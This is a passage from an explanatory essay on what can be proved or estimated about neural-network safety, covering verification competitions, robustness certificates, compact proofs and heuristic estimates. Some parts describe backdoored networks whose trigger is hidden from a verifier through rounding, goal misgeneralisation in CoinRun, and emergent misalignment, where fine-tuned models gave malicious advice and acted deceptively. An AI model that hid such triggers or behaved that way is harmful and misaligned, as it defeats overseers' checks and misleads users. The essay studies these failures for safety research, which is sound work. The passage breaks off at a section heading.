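λ is harder, because R_new(g) requires the right answers under the new conditions. Suppose a network decides whether a runway is open, and a new airport uses the same markings with a different meaning, so that the right answer differs in 30% of images. If the images look just like the old ones, D is zero. But any function that is right about an image at the old airports is wrong about the same image at the new one whenever the meaning has changed, so λ is at least 30%. No number of unlabelled images would reveal this.

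Kaindl and Kramer recognise the problem and want a classifier to give no answer outside the domain it learned. This helps when the new images look unfamiliar, but not in the airport example above, where nothing looks unusual.

Experience from the old conditions can still count as evidence of safety if engineers have good reason to think the new ones are no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has covered 69 million miles in one city without a death and then moves to another. If engineers are 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles there to support the same safety claim. If they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than it drove in the first city.

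### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that networks with equally good test results can behave quite differently in new conditions. They called this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test together do not determine which of many equally good predictors training will produce. Engineers who choose the network with the best test results may therefore not get one that copes well with new conditions.

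They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Their test accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. They found the same pattern in networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs. The performance of these networks varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

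An earlier experiment, from 2019, gave a more extreme result. Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

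Later findings were more mixed. John Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that, across many networks and several changes of data source, networks with higher accuracy on the original source usually had higher accuracy on the new one, in a nearly linear relationship. Choosing the more accurate network is therefore often sensible. But they also found exceptions, including images of tissue from different hospitals, and in 2022 Damien Teney and colleagues described real datasets on which networks with higher accuracy on the original source had lower accuracy on the new one.

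Also in 2022, Christina Baek and colleagues found a way to predict accuracy on a new source without labels. When the linear relationship holds, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line, and measuring it takes only unlabelled images. This is useful evidence, but it can't be a guarantee, because at the airport where the markings have changed their meaning, the networks would agree as often as before and be wrong much more often.

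### The wrong target

All of these bounds limit the average of some loss, and someone has to choose that loss. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either lets a self-driving car carry out a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions, an error rate of 0.008%. The rate would be the same if all four mistakes were missed dangers, but passengers would be much less safe.

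Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who knows only the number of mistakes can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when making pessimistic assumptions. This is because assumptions that look cautious need not give the lowest justified confidence in the claim. The remedy is to record and bound each type of mistake separately, which is possible only if someone has identified the dangerous type beforehand.

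A well-chosen loss doesn't guarantee safety either, since a network can learn to pursue a goal that only coincides with the intended one during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation when the network keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues documented a clear case in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent got a reward only for reaching a coin, so the reward matched the intended goal exactly. But in every training level the coin was at the far right.

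The trained agent did well on new levels of the same kind, so a tight bound on its average performance there would have been correct. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Heading for the coin and heading right had earned the same reward in every training level, so nobody could have calculated from those rewards which of the two the agent had learned. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels reduced the problem, but a designer would think to do this only after noticing that the coin was always at the end.

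## What can be proved about a trained network without a theory of learning?

Once training stops, a network is a fixed calculation. The collision-avoidance controller's output for any input can be calculated from its roughly 13,300 known weights. Formal verification starts from these weights, so it doesn't require an explanation of why gradient descent reached a good fit or why the fit generalises. It also doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so an encounter that happens once in a billion flight hours counts as much as any other.

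A property consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The network f has the property if f(x) is in Y for every x in X. In the rule about a fast intruder straight ahead, X contains every combination of distance, angles and speeds within stated ranges, and Y contains every list of five scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. A verification tool looks for a counterexample, an x in X for which f(x) is not in Y. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

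### Bounds and splits

A tool can't try every point of a continuous range, so it calculates limits on what the network can output. Take the small network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

with x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper limit through each step of the calculation. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because f(x) is just the size of x without its sign. Interval arithmetic overestimates because it treats the two neurons as independent, although they can never both be positive.

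Splitting the range at zero removes the error. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is exactly 0 and the sum is at most 1. The same holds between −1 and 0 with the neurons swapped. These two easy calculations prove that f(x) never exceeds 1 on this range.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). For the two neurons here, the lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel, so the lines always add up to 1. This method, linear bound propagation, tracks how each neuron depends on the input. For the lower limit, it can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1, and some tools search for the α that gives the tightest result.

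Linear bounds can still be too loose. For ReLU(x + ½) − ReLU(x) on the same range, the best upper limit they give is 0.75, but the true maximum is 0.5. Splitting at zero again gives the exact answer. The general method, branch and bound, works like this:

1. Calculate bounds for the whole input set. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample. If the search finds one, stop.
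3. Otherwise, split the problem in two and repeat the procedure on each part.

A split can halve the range of one input, which works well for the controller with its five inputs. For an image with thousands of inputs, splitting on a neuron is usually better. One part then covers the case where the neuron's weighted sum is positive, and the other covers the case where it is negative. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

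### Why the worst case is hard

Each split can double the number of parts. The controller has 300 ReLU neurons, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of positive and negative neurons. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle asks for values of a, b and c, each 0 or 1, that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a is 1, or b is 1, or c is 0". The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds, so adding up one such neuron per condition counts the failures. A second sum adds up a tent function for each variable, which takes two neurons and is zero only when the variable is exactly 0 or 1. If the network outputs both sums, an input can make both zero only if the puzzle has a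 solution. A fast verification method would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and solving them is a standard NP-complete problem. The competition includes 100 networks based on the same idea. Their designer knew in advance which puzzles had solutions, so the networks also test whether the tools give correct answers.

Training is also NP-complete, yet gradient descent usually succeeds. Verification is often feasible in practice too, but its difficulty depends partly on how the network is written. Suppose a ReLU neuron's weighted sum z is always between 1 and 3. Its output is always z, so a verifier never has to consider the on and off cases separately. But ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2 also equals z, and it uses two neurons that can each be on or off. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's program Relusplitter makes the same property harder to prove by rewriting a network to have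 more of these undecided neurons without changing what it computes.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It gives each neuron two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output, and at first lets them violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs violations one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. After it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often settled the rest.

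Katz and colleagues used their solver, Reluplex, to test ten properties of the collision-avoidance networks. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed value whenever the intruder is far away and much slower. They proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, which took about 110 hours in total, and ran out of time on the other four. They also ran out of time trying to prove that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. On eight simpler problems with a four-hour limit each, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

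Nine years later, three competition tools solved all 186 problems based on these ten properties, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The table shows this result and six others, each from the tool that solved the most problems in its set. The time limits are averages within each set.

| Network | Property | Weights | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
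|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Rules about scores and advisories | 13,000 | 2 min | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | Output stays close to a simple formula | 203,000 | 15 min | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | Small sensor changes have small effects; more wear never means longer life; output stays in an expected range | 60,000 to 262,000 | 6 min | 45 | 17 | 0 |
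| Power grid | Violations of physical limits stay small | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 min | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Small pixel changes don't change the class | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 1.7 min | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | Small pixel changes don't change the class | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet photographs | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the class | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

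A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of the largest network, but no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundredth of the size. A small enough change to an image switches few neurons on or off, so the tool has few separate cases to check, even in a large network. The traffic-sign networks also round their weights to +1 or −1, which makes their behaviour less smooth.

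In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Engineers shouldn't expect the same success on their own networks, because many of the problem sets came from the teams that build the tools, and a set entered the main part only if at least half of the participants voted for it.

### Certified accuracy on images

For image networks, the most common property to prove is local robustness. X contains every image in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than ε, and Y contains every output that gives the correct class the highest score. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two steps. A proof of local robustness rules out adversarial examples within ε of that photograph. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that it classifies correctly and for which a tool can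 prove local robustness.

Konstantin Kaulen measured this for six networks, using 10,000 test photographs for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph. TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, is a harder set of photographs than CIFAR-10.

| Photographs and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
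| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ladner and colleagues describe these networks as state-of-the-art for certified robustness. Their developers added a penalty based on interval arithmetic during training to tighten the bounds on the final outputs, which lowers ordinary accuracy. An image network from 2016, used in the experiment with random labels, reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than any of these networks.

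Certified accuracy can also understate how robust a network is, because it counts as a failure every photograph on which the tool ran out of time. With a permitted change of 2/255, the true robust accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network is between 60.3% and 74.6%, and that of the standard one is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is 5.7 points lower.

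Verifying a network doesn't require a theory of how training works, but how engineers train the network strongly affects what they can prove about it. Nobody has a general theory of this effect either, and developers find good training methods mostly by experiment.

### A vote under random noise

Randomised smoothing uses only a network's answers and never looks at its neurons, so it can be applied to networks of any size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. We add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image, record the network's answer, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

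R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under it to the left. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64, for pixel values between 0 and 1. If an attacker spreads a change of this size evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each number changes by about three steps out of 255. Each pixel changes by less than one step if the same change is spread over the 50,000 pixels of a runway image.

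The formula comes from the worst case. Among all networks that give the top answer with probability 0.9 under this noise, the most fragile has a single flat boundary between that answer and the others. The boundary is 1.28 standard deviations (1.28σ) from the image, because a tenth of the area under a bell curve lies beyond that point. As the image moves towards the boundary, the probability of the top answer falls, reaching one half at the boundary. For any other network with the same p, the image has to move at least as far before the probability falls to one half.

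The formula is exact, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. Engineers estimate it from a sample, which makes the certificate statistical. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, p is then at least 0.88 with 99.9% confidence, which lowers the certified radius to 0.59. The sampling procedure produces a wrong certificate at most about once in a thousand times.

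The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, so using it in flight would require the aircraft's computer to run the network many times on every camera frame. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but also hides details such as a distant runway less than ten pixels wide.

A certificate from smoothing or from an exact proof of local robustness shows that small changes to an image would not alter the network's answer, but not that the answer is right. Engineers can check the answer for a test photograph against its label, but images in use have no labels. If the network mistakes a motorway for a runway, the certificate may hold for that wrong answer too.

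### Controllers in a loop

All of these properties concern a single output, but a controller's output changes its next input. The competition described by Ladner and colleagues deals mainly with single outputs, and Sasaki (2026) reports on a companion competition for networks in a control loop. Following such a loop step by step is difficult because small overestimates accumulate. A certificate function can avoid this by turning a claim about all future time into a claim about one step.

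A Lyapunov function V measures how far a system is from its target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Suppose a region consists of all states where V is below some limit, and every step from any state in the region except the target lowers V. Then a system that starts in the region can never leave it and, under mild continuity conditions, approaches the target.

For example, let x be a drone's distance in metres to the right of its target, with negative numbers for the left. In each step, a network moves the drone by

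−½ ReLU(x) + ½ ReLU(−x)

This is always −x/2, so each step halves the distance. The output of the first network in this section, V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), also halves with each step, so the drone approaches its target from any starting point. For a real controller this is not obvious by inspection, so engineers train a second network to serve as V. They join the controller, a model of the drone's motion and two copies of V into one large network. A verification tool then checks that V is always lower at the next state than at the current one.

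A barrier certificate shows that a system never enters a dangerous state. It is a function B that is positive in every dangerous state and at most zero in every permitted starting state. If no single step can take B from zero or below to above zero, the system can never enter a dangerous state.

The proof doesn't depend on how training produced V or B, or on whether anyone understands why training worked. Training only has to produce a good candidate, which the proof then confirms or rejects. This check is necessary because learned certificates can be wrong. Of twelve learned safety certificates in the 2026 competition, for systems with two to six state variables, six turned out to be invalid. Three tools solved all twelve problems. In another set, two tools solved all 80 problems about a Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, proving 68 and refuting 12. No other tool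 solved more than nine.

These systems are small. The combined network for the drone has 275 weights, and the certificates have between 1,000 and 4,000. Such a proof has to cover every state in a region, not just the neighbourhood of one example, so it quickly becomes harder as the number of state variables grows.

The proof's value also depends on how accurate the model of motion is. In the drone problems, this model is itself a small network trained to imitate the drone's equations, so the proof doesn't automatically carry over to a real drone. Engineers would need a proved limit on how much the model can differ from the real drone, and V would have to fall by more than this difference could raise it.

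For collision avoidance, B would have to depend on the positions and speeds of both aircraft, and the one-step condition would have to hold for every manoeuvre the intruder might make. The prototype networks cannot have a valid certificate if the permitted starting positions include those from which researchers later found the system unsafe.

### When a proof is wrong

Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A verification tool and a flight computer can therefore get different answers if they add the terms of the same weighted sum in different orders.

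The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when an output lies close to the edge of Y. A network's designer can also create them deliberately. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues built image networks with a hidden trigger that changed their answers. They chose the weights so that rounding made a leading verification tool overlook the trigger and certify the network.

Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct proof. PyRAT, one of the leading tools in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. This makes its bounds safe, though a complete guarantee also has to cover the software and hardware that run the deployed network.

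Rounding has even made it difficult to judge the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could be credited with proving a property and another with refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within X. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the judges don't count the result against a tool that claims a proof.

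Verification tools can also contain ordinary programming errors. The judges recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. That record is encouraging, but Vibecheck may still have produced a wrong proof that nobody has refuted. On a set of 200 problems about two small image transformers, one tool claimed proofs for all 200 and α,β-CROWN for only 123. The set's designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so it may not expose a faulty tool.

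A better safeguard is for each tool to output its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Specifying a picture of a runway

A correct proof can still be about the wrong property. Katz and colleagues found that 35 collision-avoidance networks violated the rule that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Engineers later decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The rule had not accounted for the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, which means they may keep recommending a turn even when the intruder is far away.

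*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes a US Federal Aviation Administration proposal that separates the question of whether the stated behaviour is what people want ("intent") from the question of whether the system behaves as stated ("correctness"). Formal verification can establish correctness, but people have to judge intent.

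For the controller, the original table makes this judgement easier. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier project that divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a tool tried to prove that the network gives only advisories that the table allows there. Where the proof failed, the engineers stored the table's own entries. These boxes covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

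The runway network has no such table, and nobody can write down a formula for its X, the set of all pictures of a runway in good weather. Such a formula would have to distinguish runways from roads, and anyone who had it would have little need to train a network.

Local robustness replaces X with small neighbourhoods around photographs that engineers already have. But the changes that matter to a pilot are rarely small in this sense. If the camera moves enough to shift a white stripe by one pixel, the pixels at the stripe's edge may change by a hundred steps or more, while the certified CIFAR-10 results covered changes of at most eight steps. A cloud's shadow can darken half the image. The true corner positions also shift when the aircraft moves, so the property would have to change from one picture to the next.

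Another approach describes the camera's movement instead of the pixels. The competition's MetaRoom problems use detailed three-dimensional maps of indoor scenes to calculate how each pixel can change as a camera moves or turns. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, proving the property in 93. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers in about a seventh of a microsecond.

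A third approach uses a generative model, a network that produces images. Sydney Katz and colleagues trained one to produce the view from a taxiing aircraft from four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene. They fed its images into the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network has only those four inputs, so X is a simple range of positions, headings and scene variations, and the correct response to each position is known. The taxiing network in the competition table has this design, which is why tools could solve all 60 of its problems even though the controller works from images.

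But such a proof covers only the images that the generative model can produce. If the model never produces an image of a wet taxiway or a parked vehicle, the proof doesn't cover those scenes. It may not even apply to an ordinary camera image, because the model's version will differ in many small details. Engineers can compare generated images with real ones, but this gives a statistical estimate for the conditions in which they collected the real images. Whether the proof about the steering network applies to real images therefore depends on how well the generative model, which is also a trained network, generalises.

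## What can be guaranteed about large language models?

To verify the collision-avoidance controller, engineers needed its weights, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and they could write down all three. The developer of a language model has only the weights, and there are far more of them. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million weights, while the largest Pythia model, which is small by current standards, has 12 billion.

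The inputs are probably a worse obstacle than the model's size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Verification tools for photographs get around this by covering only small changes to each picture, which leave the right answer the same. That doesn't work well for text, because changing one token can turn "delete the file" into "keep the file".

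There is no agreed definition of Y either. Instructions for opening a lock are useful to both locksmiths and burglars, so the text alone doesn't determine whether it is harmful. For an agent, the harm also depends on what its tools do. Deleting a folder does much less harm if there is a backup. The people and programs that read the agent's output write its next inputs, so a proof about a whole task would need a model of them, just as the proof for a drone needs a model of its motion. These surroundings also change. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that models increasingly work in environments unlike those in their training, can fail to carry trained values over to them, and have to deal with various other AI systems.

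Researchers have proved limits on what one pass through a transformer can compute and bounds on a language model's average next-token loss. Neither kind of theorem restricts how a model responds when someone asks for help with a crime. One way to prove more is to first work out what the network is computing.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on a very small transformer in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to return the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, fewer than a single collision-avoidance network. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, and the copies were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

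The model has only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove its exact accuracy by running it on all of them. That takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues wanted to use an explanation of how the model works to construct a proof that takes fewer steps.

The model gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies whatever it attends to. If the list is 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the rest, so the model outputs 50. The order of the numbers has little effect.

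The first shortcut relies on attention taking weighted averages. For the list 10, 20, 50, 30, the proof only needs to check simpler lists such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30, which contain at most one number besides the largest and the last. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original list. The proof also assumes the least favourable order for each list. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, multiplied by a modest factor for the list's length.

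Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. They replace the table of attention scores with its main pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, and assume the rest takes the values that would most hurt the model's performance.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
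| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same as the 70.2% proof, with a cruder limit on one minor part | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The trick in the fourth row addresses a problem that also affects interval arithmetic. Suppose one part of the model adds 0 to a score when the largest number is odd and 10 when it is even, and another part adds 10 when it is odd and 0 when it is even, give or take 1. The total is never below 9. Adding up the worst case of each part separately gives −1, because the first part's worst case needs an odd number and the second part's needs an even one. Moving the second part's averages (10 for odd, 0 for even) into the first part before taking the worst cases gives the correct minimum of 9.

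The last row is more worrying. The minor part, a direct route from the last number to the output, has a negligible effect on the model's answers, but a loose limit on it was enough to make the whole bound vacuous.

Gross and colleagues call the general problem compounding structureless noise. The main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so the explanation is nearly exact. Yet when they simplified each of the matrices behind those scores separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error. The same thing happens whenever many errors add up. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 100. If each of three layers loosens the bound by the same factor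 of 100, the final bound is a million times too large. A proof could avoid this by explaining why the errors cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

For now, this makes compact proofs more useful for judging explanations than for certifying models. At the same proof length, the models whose attention scores were closest to the simple pattern got the tightest bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a test of any account of a model's mechanism, since a good account should give a tight bound from a short proof. The method is still far from providing guarantees for ordinary language models. The transformers in the experiment lack the small networks between attention layers that hold much of an ordinary language model's weights, and the task has an exact specification.

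### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work on compact proofs, proposes giving up proof but keeping the reasoning about mechanisms. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out this idea, called a heuristic argument. One starts by assuming that quantities are unrelated, then revises the estimate whenever someone points out a connection.

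Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two neurons fire together, and each fires on one input in 1,000. The lowest upper bound that can be proved from these two rates alone is one in 1,000. A heuristic argument starts by assuming that the neurons fire independently, which gives an estimate of one in a million. The estimate rises towards one in 1,000 if someone notices that both neurons respond to the same phrase, and falls if someone notices that one neuron suppresses the other. It is always open to revision and can be wrong in either direction.

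*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes the intended use of heuristic estimators. A second network, C, reads the model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of C over all inputs is the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is one in a billion, random testing will almost certainly return only zeros, but an estimate based on how both networks work might still be accurate. Someone still has to build C, so the problem of the missing specification remains.

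The newest result comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network without attention. They estimate its average output over random inputs without running a single input through it:

1. Describe the inputs by their averages and the way they vary together. For inputs drawn from a bell curve, this is a complete description.
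2. Work out the same quantities for the first layer's weighted sums, which takes only matrix multiplication.
3. Approximate what the non-linear step does to them. For example, if a weighted sum follows a standard bell curve, a ReLU turns its average of 0 into an average of about 0.40.
4. Repeat for every layer and read off the average output.

After a non-linear step the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks corrections, called cumulants, that describe the difference. Tracking more cumulants improves accuracy but takes more computation. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method reaches a given accuracy faster than random sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial non-linear steps, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the method beat sampling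 by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

This kind of estimation helps most with rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's weighted sum exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,700 random samples would take, they typically came within 30% of the true rate, even when the event happened only once in about 570,000 inputs. A test of 5,700 random samples would usually find no such event, and by the 3/n rule it would then show only that the rate is below about one in 1,900.

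These results apply to networks with random weights, which do nothing useful. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates get worse once the weights are no longer random. In future work, they hope to handle trained networks by splitting the weights into a structured part and a random remainder. They also conjecture that reasoning about mechanisms can match any other way of estimating an average, if one knows how training selected the weights. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

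There are good reasons to doubt heuristic estimates. Treating unexplained parts as independent is safest when nobody has arranged them, but training arranges weights, and a saboteur might too. If a designer hides a trigger phrase in a model and no one has found it, a heuristic estimate may put the chance of catastrophe near zero. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for both trained and sabotaged networks will require knowing how the weights came about, which outsiders seldom do. The method also needs a formula for the inputs, and none exists for the text that people write. Even a small average error over random networks does not guarantee an accurate estimate for a particular network. A heuristic estimate may still be the best available answer to a question that neither testing nor proof can settle.

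### Predictable loss, unpredictable behaviour

Developers can forecast a language model's loss from scaling laws, and some want to base policy on that loss. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed setting capability thresholds using perplexity together with other evaluations, and requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses one. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

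A model's behavior can also change greatly while its perplexity barely changes. Suppose one token in 10,000 decides whether an answer is harmful. If the model's loss on those tokens rises by 5 nats, its average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats.

Emergent misalignment shows how far a model's behaviour can shift without anyone noticing. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes the user hadn't asked for. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile preferences in conversations unrelated to code. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't do this, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, so insecure code alone can't be the cause. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026),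 Betley's group discovered the effect by accident.

The most direct evidence about the cause comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights. After narrow fine-tuning, the model's misalignment rate was 27.7%. The paper identifies a few directions in the model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) that existed before fine-tuning and seem to represent a kind of character. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised it to as much as 45.4%.

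A rival explanation is that fine-tuning pushes the weights in directions that help with the narrow task, some of which also happen to control other behaviour. If so, removing those directions from the weight updates should help, but the rate barely changed, to 26.6%. This result is fairly strong evidence for the first explanation, though it comes from one model.

It doesn't explain why training produces the broad change rather than a narrow one. Work cited in *Follow the Gradient* argues that "be generally malicious" is a more stable solution with a lower loss than "write insecure code and otherwise behave". The results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. They varied the learning schedule to try to reach a different solution, but found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

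*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the question open. It also cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially depending on which judge or threshold is used to score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. A figure like 27.7% is therefore best compared with others from the same experiment.

Neither generalisation bounds nor theories of implicit bias could have forecast the effect. A standard generalisation bound would have covered only new coding tasks from the same source, where the models did what their training rewarded. The bound for a change of source is vacuous for a network this flexible. Theories of implicit bias predict that training tends to find simple or stable solutions, but nobody had a way to calculate beforehand that general malice is simpler than a bad coding habit.

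Lazy training comes closest. Its kernel K compares the gradients of the model's outputs on two examples. If K isn't zero for insecure code and a request for advice, fine-tuning on the code will change the answer to the request. *Follow the Gradient* tests for this kind of overlap between the gradients for the code examples and those for harmful answers, but those answers came from models that were already misaligned. To find such an overlap before 2025, someone would have had to think of comparing code with malicious advice.

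Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This could become a practical early warning for known risks, but it is an observed correlation and covers only the questions that someone chose to ask.

### What developers offer instead

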